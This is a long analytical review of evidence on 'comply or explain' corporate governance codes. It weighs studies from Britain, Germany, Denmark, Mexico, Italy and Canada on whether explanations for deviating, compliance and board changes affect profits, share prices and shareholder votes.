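MacNeil and Li (2006), in *“Comply or Explain”*, studied companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, that had deviated from the code year after year. To judge a deviation on its merits, an investor has to compare the code's recommendation with what the company does instead. MacNeil and Li suspected that investors avoided this work by looking at the share price. They asked whether good results let a board keep arrangements that investors would otherwise oppose, whereas most researchers ask whether good governance leads to good results.

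Researchers found a prima facie link between a company's share price performance and its investors' tolerance of deviation. The evidence can't support much more than that, because the persistent deviators in an index of 100 companies are a small group whose investors had already tolerated deviation for years. A company whose investors lost patience and made it comply would not be in the group.

The link also has a more favourable interpretation. If one person is both chair and chief executive and the company's shares do well, investors may reasonably conclude that the arrangement does no harm. But an explanation is most useful before results turn bad.

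Ronoowah and Seetanah (2024) reached a similar view in *Governance disclosure quality and firm performance*, which studied the quality of explanations in an emerging economy. When a company there did not comply, investors seemed to care more about its performance than about its explanation.

If MacNeil and Li are right, it becomes much harder to learn anything by comparing the profits of companies that comply and companies that deviate. Suppose that governance has no effect on profits. Of 200 companies, 100 comply and 100 deviate, and in each group half earn a 10% return on their assets and half earn 4%. Investors leave the successful deviators alone but press 30 of the weak ones into complying. The 70 companies that still deviate then earn an average of

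(50 × 10% + 20 × 4%) / 70 = 8.3%

and the 130 that comply earn

(50 × 10% + 80 × 4%) / 130 = 6.3%

A researcher would find that deviating companies earn two percentage points more, even though deviating did not raise their earnings. This is reverse causation, because the companies' success is what allows them to deviate.

### Do companies with good explanations perform better?

The most direct evidence comes from a chapter in Arcot's *Essays in Corporate Finance* (2007), written with Valentina Bruno. Arcot and Bruno used the same 245 British companies as Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, with 1,282 usable annual observations from 1998 to 2004, and scored each company on eight recommendations. Following a recommendation earned five points, as did a deviation that the company justified in detail by its own circumstances. Other deviations earned four points if the problem was transitional, three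 for a limited justification, two for repeating the code's own language, one for an uninformative statement and none for silence. A company that followed six recommendations, fully justified one deviation and said nothing about another would score 35 out of 40.

Their main outcome was the company's return on assets (operating profit divided by total assets) in the next year, minus the median for its industry. Their regressions controlled for size, age, growth, debt and current profitability, among other factors.

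| Comparison | Difference in return on assets (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance, against any deviation | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Each additional deviation | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Each additional point on the 40-point score | +0.15 | 0.07 |
| Every deviation fully justified, against all other companies | +2.6 | 1.3 |
| Every deviation fully justified, against full compliance | +2.5 | 1.4 |
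| At least one deviation with no reason or an uninformative one, against all other companies | −1.3 | 0.8 |

Arcot and Bruno found that the number of deviations did not predict later profits, but a score that gave credit for explanations did. Their result supports the claim that a company with a good reason to deviate is no worse governed than one that complies.

It is less clear that companies that fully justify every deviation do better. They account for only 55 of the 1,282 observations, and the 95% confidence interval for their advantage over all other companies runs from about 0.1 to 5.1 percentage points. The most important comparison for comply or explain is between deviating companies with good reasons and those without. That gap was about 2.6 points, but with a p-value of 0.13, it could easily be due to chance. When Arcot and Bruno used a coarser scale that also counted transitional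 explanations as good, the group grew to 158 observations and its advantage over all other companies was 2.0 points. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but a transitional deviation, such as being briefly short of a director, isn't a deliberate choice of a better board.

Arcot and Bruno tested for reverse causation and found that governance scores predicted later profits, but past profits did not predict later scores. They acknowledge that a board might still change its governance because it expects bad results.

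Lasting differences between companies are a bigger problem. Researchers often deal with these by comparing each company with itself over time, but the scores changed too little for that, so Arcot and Bruno adjusted for industry instead. But well-run companies may still both earn more and write better explanations, and the regression would then attribute the effect of good management to the explanations. Ownership may matter too, since Arcot and Bruno later found that companies with a dominant shareholder deviate more without performing worse.

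Arcot and Bruno found that companies that switched to full compliance during the study period earned less, even after switching, than those that had always complied. They take this as evidence against pressing every company to comply. The same result would appear if investors mainly pressed weak companies to comply. But then deviating companies would be more profitable on average than complying ones, and Arcot and Bruno found no such difference, so this pressure cannot fully explain the result.

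Arcot and Bruno then compared the returns of share portfolios from July 1999 to June 2005, adjusting for market movements, company size, book value relative to market value, and momentum. If investors had already priced in the quality of explanations, later returns should not depend on it. Fully compliant companies did no better or worse than the rest, but companies that fully justified every deviation beat fully compliant ones by 1.33% a month. They conclude that investors monitor compliance but give too little attention to the reasons for deviating.

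A gap of 1.33% a month compounds to about 17% a year, which is a large difference to attribute to a few paragraphs in an annual report. The better-performing portfolio held fewer than ten companies in an average year, so a few shares that happened to do well could have produced the gap. The difference in returns also disappeared when Arcot and Bruno sorted companies by their total score, which uses all the explanations. The share returns are therefore only weak evidence that investors overlooked something, and the study's profit results are stronger.

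### Canada's 47 recommended practices

Luo and Salterio (2014) asked in *Governance Quality in a “Comply or Explain” Governance Disclosure Regime* whether Canadian companies use their freedom to choose practices that suit them and add value. They scored boards on the code's 47 recommended practices, using three versions of the score that differed in how they treated companies that explained or adopted an alternative.

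*Real Effects of the German Corporate Governance Code* (Ali, 2024) reviews 24 studies of codes and their economic effects, and describes Luo and Salterio's sample as 650 listed companies in 2006. Higher scores were associated with a higher Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets, but only weakly with a higher return on equity, the profit earned on shareholders' money.

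Very few of the companies followed all 47 practices, so nearly all of them were choosing which to follow, and the result suggests that at least some of their choices were sensible. But the study covers a single year, so it cannot show whether a company's value rose after it chose its practices or was already high. Tobin's Q is also an awkward measure here because it rises with a company's growth prospects as well as its performance, which is why Arcot and Bruno preferred return on assets. A fast-growing company may have a high Q and also the money to design its own arrangements and describe them well.

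### German and Danish companies

Germany has produced the most studies of compliance and share value, but their results conflict. Three found that investors reward compliance. Drobetz and colleagues (2004) rated companies by questionnaire soon after the German code appeared, and found that better-rated companies had higher market values. Goncharov, Werner and Zimmermann (2006), in *Does Compliance with the German Corporate Governance Code Have an Impact on Stock Valuation?*, found that declared compliance helped explain share prices. Kaspereit and colleagues (2015) found that compliance lowered the cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand.

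Bassen and colleagues (2009) found that more compliant companies had a lower Tobin's Q, while Stiglbauer (2010) found no effect of compliance. Mahr, Nowak and Rott (2016), in *The (Ir)relevance of Disclosure of Compliance with Corporate Governance Codes*, also found no effect, either in the days around the declarations of compliance or in the long run.

Rose (2004), in *Bestyrelsessammensætning og finansiel performance i danske børsnoterede virksomheder*, found that following the Danish code's recommendations on board composition did not improve performance. But a later study by the same researcher, *Firm performance and comply or explain disclosure in corporate governance* (Rose, 2016), found that Danish companies with higher disclosure scores were more profitable.

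| Study | Sample | Outcome | Result | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drobetz and colleagues | 91 German companies | Tobin's Q, market-to-book ratio, share returns | Better with higher ratings | Most of the returns came before the ratings |
| Goncharov and colleagues | 61 large German companies, 2002–2003 | Share prices | Higher with more compliance | The correction for reverse causation is doubtful |
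| Bassen and colleagues | 100 large German companies, 2005 | Tobin's Q | Lower with more compliance | One year, no correction |
| Stiglbauer | 100 German companies, 2007 | Market-to-book ratio, shareholder returns | No effect | One year |
| Kaspereit and colleagues | German companies, 2003–2012 | Estimated cost of equity | Lower with more compliance | The outcome depends on a forecasting model |
| Mahr and colleagues | German companies, from 2002 | Share returns | No effect | Good and bad reasons may cancel out |
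| Rose (2004) | Danish listed companies | Financial performance | No effect | Companies may already have chosen what suited them |
| Rose (2016) | Danish listed companies, 2010 | Returns on assets and equity | Higher with higher scores | One year, no correction |

Some of the positive results look weaker on closer inspection. Drobetz and colleagues sent their questionnaire to 253 companies after the code appeared in February 2002, and 91 replied. They compared the share returns of highly and poorly rated companies between January 1998 and March 2002. If the ratings describe companies as they were in 2002, nearly all the returns predate the governance being rated, so successful companies may simply have had better governance by the time of the survey.

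Goncharov and colleagues tried to deal with reverse causation by using instruments, which are variables that affect share prices only through compliance and so isolate its effect. These included board size, ownership, takeover activity, debt and company size. Most of the instruments plausibly affect share prices directly. Heavy debt, for example, makes shares riskier however many recommendations the company follows.

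Kaspereit and colleagues estimated that following one more of the German code's roughly 80 recommendations cut the cost of equity by 0.17 percentage points. At that rate, following ten more would cut it by 1.7 points. That seems too much for changes such as adding an age limit for directors, so the estimate may reflect some other characteristic of companies that comply more.

Correcting for reverse causation does not consistently shift the results in one direction. Goncharov and colleagues still found a positive effect after correcting for it, while Stiglbauer found none after a similar correction. According to Ali's tabulation, about half of the studies in the review made no such correction.

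If every company chose the board that suited it, those that complied and those that deviated should do about equally well, so the null results are what supporters of comply or explain would hope to find. Rose took them as a reason to criticise the Copenhagen exchange's comply-or-explain requirement, arguing in a companion article with nearly the same title as the 2004 paper that more compliance with the board recommendations did not create more value. That finding is a better argument against making the recommendations compulsory than against letting companies explain why they deviate.

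Rose's 2016 study scored companies on 71 recommendations. The total score was linked to profits, as were the scores for board composition and pay, but the score for risk management and internal controls was not. Because the study measured accounting profits, it provides little evidence of how investors reacted.

Ali went further than the earlier German studies by grading the explanations given from 2015 to 2018 by companies in the Prime Standard, the stricter segment of the Frankfurt exchange. The categories ranged from generic statements, through partial compliance and promises to comply later, to reasons specific to the company. Combined scores for compliance and quality were not associated with better performance, measured by Tobin's Q. Worse performance was associated with both generic and specific explanations among large companies, and with partial compliance and alternative practices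 among small ones.

Ali suggests that the market may prefer compliance to any explanation. The results for large companies are consistent with investors treating all deviations alike, but also with companies in trouble deviating more and having more to explain. Ali tested for this kind of problem, but it is hard to rule out, as it was in the earlier studies.

The German results differ from Arcot and Bruno's, since the companies that gave the best explanations did well in Britain and badly in Germany. The studies are more than ten years apart and use different outcomes, and a German company with a controlling family may worry less about how investors judge its reasons. Neither result is enough to support a general rule about explanations.

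### Why a compliance score cannot measure an explanation

Suppose two companies each deviate from one of a code's 50 recommendations, giving both a compliance score of 98%. One gives a good reason, and its shares rise by 2% when investors read it. The other gives a bad reason, and its shares fall by 2%. A researcher who compares compliance scores with share prices will find that deviating has no effect on average, even though investors read both explanations and priced them correctly.

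Studies that find no effect on share prices cannot show whether investors weigh companies' explanations or ignore deviations altogether. Higher share prices at compliant companies are also ambiguous, because investors may be penalising every deviation without reading the explanation, or they may have read the explanations and found most of them bad.

According to Ali, Mahr and colleagues asked foreign institutional investors to classify the explanations that German companies gave for deviating, and the investors thought only a small fraction were reasonable and unavoidable. If most reasons were poor, reactions to good and bad ones could hardly have cancelled out, and deviating companies' share prices should have fallen on average if investors were discerning. They did not, even though, as Mahr and colleagues note, many people had expected the declarations to move prices. This is fairly good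 evidence that investors in the German market did not punish poor explanations in the code's early years. However, the deviations may have been too minor to affect a company's value, or investors may have known about them before the declarations came out.

Compliance scores also include companies' mistakes and false claims about their own compliance. *Comply or explain? Investor protection through Corporate Governance Codes* compares what Italian listed companies declared with an indicator of what they actually did, and finds that they complied much less than they claimed. If such errors are random, they make any real effect of compliance look smaller. If badly run companies overclaim more than others, the bias is worse, because some of the worst-run companies get the highest scores.

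A score that includes explanations is better but still combines how much a company deviates with how well it explains itself. On Arcot and Bruno's scale, a company with one unexplained deviation scores 35, while a company with three deviations and a limited justification for each scores 34. The nearly equal totals don't show that the second company deviated more and explained more. A high grade for an explanation also doesn't show that investors believed it. To measure what an explanation is worth, researchers have to compare companies that give different reasons for the same deviation.

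### How shareholders vote

Shareholder votes reflect the mechanism the codes rely on more directly than share prices do, because shareholders vote on particular directors. The evidence shows that some investors act on what companies disclose.

Bakke, Field and colleagues (2026) studied a Canadian rule, introduced in 2014, that requires companies to disclose their policies on the gender diversity of their boards. Investors responded by contacting companies more and voting more often against boards with few women. When regulators announced the rule, the shares of the companies most likely to be affected rose more than usual, so investors apparently expected the rule to benefit those companies.

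This gives some support to the view that investors will use their votes. But the number of women on a board is easy to count, and an investor can vote against a board with only one woman without reading the company's explanation. Investors who opposed every such board would be enforcing a quota. To test whether explanations affect votes, one would have to compare votes at companies with equally few women on their boards, some of which explained this well and some badly.

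The reasons that institutional investors publish for their votes also don't show whether they considered the company's explanation. When they oppose directors, they most often cite a lack of independence or diversity on the board, and these complaints generally match the facts about the company. An investor who writes that the chair is not independent has noticed the deviation, but may have either read the company's explanation and rejected it or followed a policy of opposing all such chairs. Many funds also take advice from proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote, so a fund's vote may reflect the adviser's reading of the company's report.

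High shareholder support is also hard to interpret. The shareholders who backed Smurfit Kappa's long-serving chair may have found the company's explanation persuasive, or they may have been content with the company's results, as MacNeil and Li would predict.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities, because the researcher decides what investors see. Few experiments have studied comply or explain, and those closest to the question vary something other than the explanation.

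*The effect of implementation of the Stewardship Code on nonprofessional investors' judgment and decision-making* (2023) describes an experiment on a code that sets out how institutional investors should oversee the companies they own. Implementing the code could make nonprofessional investors think less of a company, the opposite of what the code's supporters intended, perhaps because it suggested that the company needed watching. An explanation might have the same effect by drawing attention to a deviation that readers would have missed, but the experiment did not test this. Ahmed Haji (2020) designed an experiment specifically about comply-or-explain rules, based on theories of how people reason when they have to account for themselves to an audience. It is more relevant to the people who write explanations than to those who read them.

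A direct test would be simple. Researchers could write six versions of an annual report from a company whose chair has served for twelve years. The versions would differ only in the explanation for the chair's tenure, which would be missing, generic or specific, and in the company's recent returns, which would be good or poor. Professional investors would each read one version, chosen at random, then say how they would vote on the chair and what they would pay for the shares.

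In an experiment that varied a company's returns and its explanation for deviating, investors who distinguish good explanations from bad ones should support a specific explanation more than a generic one, whatever the returns. If MacNeil and Li are right, votes should depend on returns and hardly at all on the explanation. If the generic explanation did as well as the specific one and both won more support than no explanation, that would suggest investors check only whether a reason is given. Investors would probably read more carefully in an experiment than in a busy voting season, so evidence that they ignored the explanation would be more convincing than evidence that they used it.

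## What changed when codes were introduced

A code can change what boards do even if the explanations companies give are useless to investors. Some boards will comply because they would rather not explain a deviation, or because they expect a law if too few companies cooperate. To detect this effect, researchers need to compare how companies behaved before and after a code appeared, and compare any change with that at similar companies that had no reason to change.

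### Dismissing chief executives in Britain

Before the Cadbury Report, executives dominated British boards. In 1988, outside (non-executive) directors had a majority at only 21 of the Financial Times' 500 leading companies, and at 328 of them one person was both chair and chief executive. The Cadbury code recommended at least three outside directors and different people in the two roles. Dahya, McConnell and Travlos (2002) asked in *The Cadbury Committee, Corporate Performance, and Top Management Turnover* whether boards that followed this advice became more willing to dismiss a failing chief executive, which is one of the few board decisions that people outside the company can observe.

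They followed 460 randomly chosen industrial companies from 1989 to 1996, replacing any that left the stock market with one of similar size. They counted a chief executive's departure as forced if the press reported a dismissal. They also counted it as forced if a chief executive under 60 resigned or left while the company was doing badly, unless the press mentioned illness or a new job.

| Companies | Number | Forced departures a year, before | Forced departures a year, after |
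|---|---|---|---|
| Followed both recommendations throughout | 150 | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Began to follow both | 288 | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Never followed both | 22 | 3.3% | 1.1% |

For the companies that began to comply, "before" and "after" mean the four years on each side of the change. For the others, they mean 1989–1992 and 1993–1996. The rate rose by 2.3 percentage points among the new compliers and fell by 0.6 percentage points among the companies that had complied all along, a difference of 2.9 points a year. The 22 companies that never complied are too few to draw much of a conclusion from.

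The extra dismissals happened mostly at companies that were doing badly. Among the new compliers, forced departures rose from 16 to 31 in the quarter of companies that were least profitable relative to their industry, and from 8 to 20 in the next quarter. The most profitable quarter had none in either period. Dahya and colleagues estimate that if the new compliers had already been following the code in the four years before they complied, they would have had 54 forced departures instead of 30.

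Forced departures are linked to poor performance partly by definition, because the researchers used press reports of bad results to help decide which departures were forced. But the link also strengthened when they counted every departure, and the definition cannot explain why forced departures increased only at companies that changed their boards.

It is less certain that the code itself caused the increase. Of the 288 new compliers, 86 had changed their boards by the end of December 1992, the month the final report came out. Some may have anticipated the report, but others were probably changing anyway. Scandals and a recession had also made shareholders less patient. *Executive turnover in UK firms*, which covers 1990 to 1995, finds that after Cadbury, poorly performing managers lost their jobs sooner, but it finds no evidence that boards were responsible. However, a general change in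 attitudes should also have raised dismissals at the companies that already complied, and dismissals there did not rise.

Dahya and colleagues attribute the change to outside directors. As their share of the board grew, dismissals became more closely tied to poor results, although the statistical evidence is borderline (p-values of 0.07 to 0.08). Separating the chair from the chief executive made no detectable difference.

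### Outside directors and profits

Dahya and colleagues acknowledge that a board can dismiss more chief executives without running a better company. Dahya and McConnell (2007), in *Board Composition, Corporate Performance, and the Cadbury Committee Recommendation*, therefore looked at profits. Of the 1,124 industrial companies in their sample, 509 reached three outside directors between 1989 and 1996, 336 had at least three throughout and 279 never reached three.

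The average return on assets rose from 7.76% in the year before a company reached three outside directors to 9.71% two years after. For a company of average size, the increase was worth about £4.3 million a year before tax. The researchers compared the increase with the change at other companies over the same years.

| Comparison companies | Their change (percentage points) | Adopters' additional gain |
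|---|---|---|
| Always had three, same industry | +0.12 | 1.83 |
| Always had three, same industry and similar earlier profits | +0.44 | 1.51 |
| Never had three, same industry | +0.26 | 1.69 |
| Never had three, same industry and similar earlier profits | +0.05 | 1.90 |

The comparisons matter because many companies appointed their third outside director in 1992 or 1993, just as the economy was recovering. Profits rose everywhere, but more at the adopters. Matching on earlier profits also accounts for companies' tendency to recover after a bad spell whatever they do. Most of the gain came from slower growth in overheads, which a more demanding board could plausibly have brought about. Investors also seem to have welcomed the appointments, since share prices rose slightly more on news of them than on news of new executive directors.

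Dahya and McConnell say they cannot rule out reverse causation. Managers who expected good years may have accepted outside directors because they had little to fear from them, and managers who expected trouble may have kept them out. They tried to correct for this with instruments, as Goncharov and colleagues did in Germany. In the comparison with companies that always had three outside directors, none of the four instruments significantly predicted which companies were adopters, so the correction adds little. The main result also depends somewhat on leaving out extreme values. With every company included, some of the differences were no longer statistically significant, apparently because of six unusual comparison companies.

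These profit figures also weaken an argument in the 2002 study. Dahya and colleagues considered whether troubled companies had adopted the code to calm their shareholders and would have replaced their chief executives anyway. They argued against this on the grounds that adopters' profits had been normal for their industries. In the larger sample, adopters earned less than both comparison groups in the year before the change, and their profits had been falling. The two studies define adoption differently, but the possibility that trouble led to both the new directors and the dismissals deserves more weight than Dahya and colleagues gave it.

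Other recommendations may account for some of the gain. The Cadbury code also called for an audit committee of at least three non-executives, so many companies probably set one up when they appointed their third non-executive. *The Cadbury Code Reforms and Corporate Performance* (2009) also finds better performance at companies that adopted the code, and links this to having an audit or remuneration committee. Like Dahya and McConnell, it finds no benefit from separating the chair and chief executive, which is among the best-known recommendations in the British code.

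In Dahya and McConnell's study, the companies that moved to three outside directors had caught up by 1996 with those that had always had three, unlike the companies in Arcot and Bruno's study that switched to full compliance between 1998 and 2004. Perhaps the companies with most to gain from outside directors appointed them early, and those that waited until the late 1990s had less to gain.

### Why this does not test the option to explain

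The British studies are fairly good evidence that companies changed their boards in response to the code and that the new outside directors did some good. A compulsory rule might have achieved the same, so the value of the option to explain depends on the companies that used it.

In Dahya and McConnell's sample, 279 companies never had three outside directors. The option not to comply was useful to them if they had good reasons and would have done worse with more outsiders on the board. Dahya and McConnell presume that complying would have done these companies more harm than good, but they do not test this. Profits hardly changed at the non-compliers they matched with adopters by industry and earlier profits. Not complying did no visible harm, but nobody knows how these companies would have done with three outside directors.

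Neither British study looked at the explanations. A better test would divide the 279 companies by whether their reasons for deviating were specific or empty. If the first group had kept up with the adopters while the second had fallen behind, the explanations would have shown which companies were right to deviate.

Showing that outside directors caused the improvement is also somewhat at odds with showing that companies benefited from having a choice. To establish causation, Dahya and McConnell argue that the code pushed companies into appointing directors they would not otherwise have wanted. On average, adopters had been listed for 18 years before they reached three outside directors, and no company that reached three went back. If this argument is right, the improvement looks less like the result of companies freely choosing between complying and explaining.

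Poor explanations may have helped to change behaviour. In Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' sample, companies with poor explanations began to comply sooner than the rest. A board that cannot think of a convincing reason may find it easier to appoint another director than to publish a weak excuse every year. In that case, the duty to explain puts pressure on the board to comply, and can improve it even if investors learn nothing from the explanations.

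### Mexico: more compliance, no visible benefit

Mexico published a voluntary code in September 1999. Listed companies had to report to the stock exchange on how far they followed it, according to the *Corporate Governance Code for Mexico*. Price, Román and Rountree (2011), in *The impact of governance reform on performance and transparency*, found that compliance rose significantly between 2000 and 2004, but that the companies that complied more were neither more profitable nor more transparent.

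They were, however, more likely to pay dividends. The researchers' own summary, *The Impact of Governance Reform*, interprets this as a sign that compliance had not reassured investors. Paying dividends leaves controlling owners less cash to misuse, so it is a more convincing promise of good behaviour than a compliance report, but it is also more expensive.

Macías and Román (2014), in *Consecuencias económicas de la reforma de gobierno corporativo*, studied 107 Mexican companies over the same years and reached similar conclusions. The share of companies that followed at least 80% of the recommendations rose from 17% in the first year to 65% by 2004. Neither return on assets nor Tobin's Q was higher at companies that complied more. Román worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

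Macías and Román suggest that much of the change was symbolic. Independent directors held 44% of board seats on average, well above the legal minimum of 25%, but many were linked to controlling families and company insiders through seats on each other's boards. A director could therefore meet the definition of independence and still be reluctant to oppose the family, which would be a case of decoupling. Companies with less concentrated ownership performed better when they complied more, which fits this interpretation.

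The Mexican results are weaker evidence about the code than they may seem. New securities laws in 2001 and 2003 also changed boards and introduced the 25% minimum, so the code alone did not produce the rise in independent directors. The code also covered every listed company, which left no unaffected group for comparison. If the reforms had helped all companies equally, comparing those that complied more with those that complied less would not have shown the benefit.

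Price and colleagues conclude that monitoring by the market is not enough without stronger laws to protect small shareholders. This is plausible because British investors could remove a board that ignored them, while outside investors in a Mexican family company usually could not. But codes can also change little in countries with strong investors. Bianchi, Ciavarella and colleagues (2010), in *Comply or explain? Investor protection through Corporate Governance Codes*, cite a 2005 study by De Jong and colleagues, who found that an early Dutch code, from the Peters Committee, did not affect companies' governance or the link between governance and company value. Investors were sceptical of the code, probably because nobody enforced it.

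### Declared and effective compliance in Italy

Bianchi and colleagues, who worked for the Italian securities regulator, mainly wanted to check whether companies that claimed to follow the Italian code really did. They focused on its recommendations on related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and the people who control or run it. A controlling shareholder who sells the company a building at an inflated price takes money from the other shareholders. This is a serious risk in Italy, where most listed companies have a controlling shareholder.

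According to Assonime, the association of Italian listed companies, 85.9% of companies had adopted a procedure for such deals in line with the code. Bianchi and colleagues read the reports of 236 companies for 2007 and scored the procedures from 0 to 5. A company could earn up to two points for how clearly and broadly it defined the deals that needed special approval, and one more for each of three safeguards: an opinion from the audit committee, advice from independent experts, and a rule that directors with an interest in the deal leave the room or abstain. Optional safeguards earned less.

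The average score was 1.76. Only 77 companies, or 32.6%, scored more than 2, the level the researchers required for effective compliance.

Some of the gap between 85.9% and 32.6% comes from the researchers' standard, which was stricter than the code. Companies had to report whether they followed the code's principles and criteria, but were only urged to consider the safeguards in its commentary. For example, a company might set a threshold in euros for important deals, exempt ordinary business, and always ask the audit committee for an opinion on deals above the threshold. It would score 1 for the definition and 1 for the opinion, and fail the test with a total of 2, yet it could reasonably claim to follow the code. The two percentages also come from slightly different sets of companies.

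The standard was also lenient because the researchers scored what companies wrote about their procedures, not how they handled actual deals. A company with an excellent written procedure could have ignored it. The study therefore shows that many companies with thin procedures declared compliance, but not how many small shareholders lost money as a result. Because it covers a single year, it also can't show whether procedures had improved since Italy introduced its code in 1999.

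Bianchi and colleagues also found that companies' procedures scored higher where small shareholders had appointed a director, where independent directors had a majority on the audit committee, and where institutional investors attended shareholder meetings. The number of independent directors on the whole board made no difference. Bianchi, Ciavarella and colleagues (2014), in *Regulation and self-regulation of related party transactions in Italy*, later studied how companies used the options in the rules on these deals. Again, the number of independent directors did not seem to matter, but companies with a director nominated by institutional investors had stricter procedures. Who chose a director may therefore matter more than whether the director formally counts as independent, as the evidence on Mexican boards also suggests.

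### Women on Canadian boards

Counting the women on a board doesn't require interpreting a procedure. Since the end of 2014, most companies on Canada's main stock exchange have had to disclose how many of their directors and senior executives are women. They must also disclose whether they have a policy or a target for increasing the number, and explain why if they lack either one. The rule does not recommend a number, so a company with no women directors does not have to explain why it has none.

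Women's share of board seats rose from 11% in the first year to 29% in the tenth, according to Lexpert's *Securities regulators publish 10th annual report on women's representation in leadership positions*. The share of companies with at least one woman on the board rose from 49% to 90%. The tenth review covered 574 companies, according to Bennett Jones' *Canadian Securities Administrators Publish Tenth Report Regarding Women on Boards*.

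Explanations probably had little to do with the rise in the number of women on boards. The Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA), the umbrella body for the country's securities regulators, reported in its *Review of Disclosure Regarding Women on Boards and in Executive Officer Positions* (2024) that only 44% of companies had a target for women on the board in the tenth year. The other 56% had to explain why they had none. The CSA did not assess the quality of companies' disclosures in the 2023 edition of the review.

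It is hard to say how much of the increase the rule caused, because boards in many countries were appointing more women over the same decade. The rule covers senior executives as well as directors, but the share of the same companies with at least one woman executive rose only from 60% to 72%. This fits the view that disclosure works mainly where investors can act on it, since shareholders vote on directors but not on executives. Companies may also find it easier to recruit an outside director than to promote a senior manager.

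Quotas have produced faster change. In 2003, Norway passed a law requiring at least 40% of each sex on the boards of public limited companies, but gave companies until mid-2005 to comply voluntarily. They fell short, so the government made the quota binding, and companies that didn't meet it could ultimately be dissolved. Women's share of seats rose from about 9% in 2003 to about 40% in 2008. Canada started from a similar level and reached 29% in twice that time. In the tenth year, Canadian companies filled 37% of vacated seats with women, down from 43% the year before. If women kept filling 37% of vacated seats and left boards at the same rate as men, their share would level off at about 37%.

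A quota is the better tool if the aim is a fixed percentage by a fixed date. But it makes no exception for a company with a good reason for missing the target, and some Norwegian companies changed their legal form to avoid their country's quota. The Canadian rule left companies free to decide, and many moved in the intended direction.

In April 2025 the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA) paused work on changes to the rule, according to Mondaq's *CSA pauses climate-related and diversity-related disclosure projects* (2025). Davies' *CSA Pauses Climate and Diversity Disclosure Rules* notes that companies must still make the existing disclosures.

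Other countries may not be able to copy the model. In December 2024 a US federal appeals court struck down a Nasdaq rule requiring most listed companies to have at least two directors from under-represented groups or explain why they did not. The court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission had no authority to approve the rule, even though companies could satisfy it with an explanation.

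## What directors and investors say about explaining

Researchers have asked company secretaries, directors and investors whether boards avoid explaining because investors punish it or because boards wrongly expect punishment, which votes and share prices don't show. The answers need checking against other evidence, because directors can blame outsiders for their own bland statements and investors have reason to exaggerate how carefully they read explanations.

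### How companies write their explanations

The most detailed evidence comes from 48 interviews in Britain and Germany. Sanderson, Seidl and colleagues (2010), in *Flexible or Not?*, drew the interviewees from the 130 largest listed companies in each country. Most of the British interviewees were company secretaries, who handle a board's papers and reporting, and most of the Germans were in-house lawyers. The researchers date the interviews to 2006 and 2007, but the project summary, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Soft Regulation*, dates the fieldwork to 2007 and 2008. The researchers don't report how they chose people within these companies, and those who agreed to talk may have taken the code more seriously than those who declined.

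One British company secretary started each year from the previous statement and changed little, partly because "I don't get much feedback on it". Others checked their statements against lists of requirements, sent them to lawyers and auditors, and looked at what other companies had written. At one family-controlled German company, drafting took an hour and the supervisory board discussed the result for five minutes.

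This testimony is believable because people rarely want to be known for reusing a document. It also fits the finding by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues that most companies kept their first explanation until they complied. It suggests that they did so because a secretary who hears nothing from investors has little reason to write a better one.

Some companies took more care. One secretary gave the board a table every year comparing the code with the company's own arrangements. Another reminded directors who wanted to deviate that they would have to publish their reasons, and the board then discussed whether those reasons were good enough. Where this happens, the duty to explain makes directors think even if no investor reads the explanation. But the secretaries were describing their own work, and outsiders cannot use the annual report to check what they said.

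### Is the pressure to comply real?

Almost all the British interviewees saw companies moving towards full compliance. One called comply or explain "a bit of a myth" for companies in the FTSE 100. Another thought a company could explain forgetting to hold a meeting of the non-executives, but not a deviation on anything important. A third pointed out that defending a trivial deviation takes more management time than complying.

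Only about half of the 30 largest British companies reported full compliance in the statements the same research team studied, so the claim that large companies had to comply with everything is not literally true. The British companies that deviated did so about twice on average, compared with more than five times in Germany. These figures fit a weaker claim, also made by several interviewees, that companies could explain minor or temporary deviations but had to follow the core of the code.

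However, they may have followed the code because they agreed with it, not because they felt pressure. Most British interviewees thought it described what well-run companies already did. German interviewees, especially at smaller companies, more often felt that outsiders had imposed the code on them. A few companies rejected it altogether.

One institutional investor told Sanderson and colleagues about a meeting at which directors complained that they had to lose an excellent non-executive because he had served nine years. The investors told them to keep him, stop counting him as independent and explain. The directors still insisted he had to go. The researchers found little evidence that investors were increasing the pressure to comply, and thought companies had come to demand full compliance of themselves.

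This conclusion depends on a few background interviews with investors, who had reason to sound flexible. Still, Smurfit Kappa's shareholders later did what this investor described and re-elected the company's long-serving chair.

In *The Limits of Flexible Regulation* (Sanderson, Seidl and Roberts, 2013), three of the researchers returned to the interviews. They now attributed most of the pressure to comply to the media, the public and government, and only some of it to companies misunderstanding investors. The clearest case is executive pay in Germany, where the pressure on companies that explained came from the government rather than their shareholders. About a third of companies had explained why they would not publish each executive's pay, as the code allowed. According to one interviewee, a minister gave them another year to comply and then brought in a law.

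The FRC puts more of the blame on companies. It concluded in 2021 that too many of the 100 companies in its sample tried to declare strict compliance, and that this led to boilerplate. The FRC has an interest in blaming how companies use its code rather than the code itself, and its figures show that full compliance was common but not the reasons for it.

Roberts, Sanderson and colleagues (2020), in *The UK Corporate Governance Code Principle of ‘Comply or Explain’*, try to explain why directors feel bound by a voluntary code. They use the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of subjection, in which people who know that others judge them by a norm begin to govern themselves by it. On this view, a code works mainly by changing what directors expect of themselves. Some directors refused the British code, some complied while privately remaining cynical, and some embraced it.

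Boards with very different attitudes can therefore publish identical statements, and Roberts and colleagues conclude that visible compliance is not a reliable sign of an effective board. This fits Arcot and Bruno's finding that the number of deviations did not predict profits. The idea of subjection is harder to test, because a director who has absorbed the norm and one who fears a bad vote would both tell an interviewer that they had no choice.

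### What directors' associations want

Directors' associations agree that companies comply too readily, and they hold investors and proxy advisers largely responsible. In October 2015 ecoDa, the European confederation of these associations, and the accounting firm Mazars published a study of codes and monitoring across the EU. Lars-Erik Forsgårdh, a former ecoDa chair, wrote in Board Agenda that institutional investors, asset managers and proxy advisers often regard deviations as inferior. Mazars' *Corporate Governance across the EU* adds that larger companies in particular seem to feel pressure to comply.

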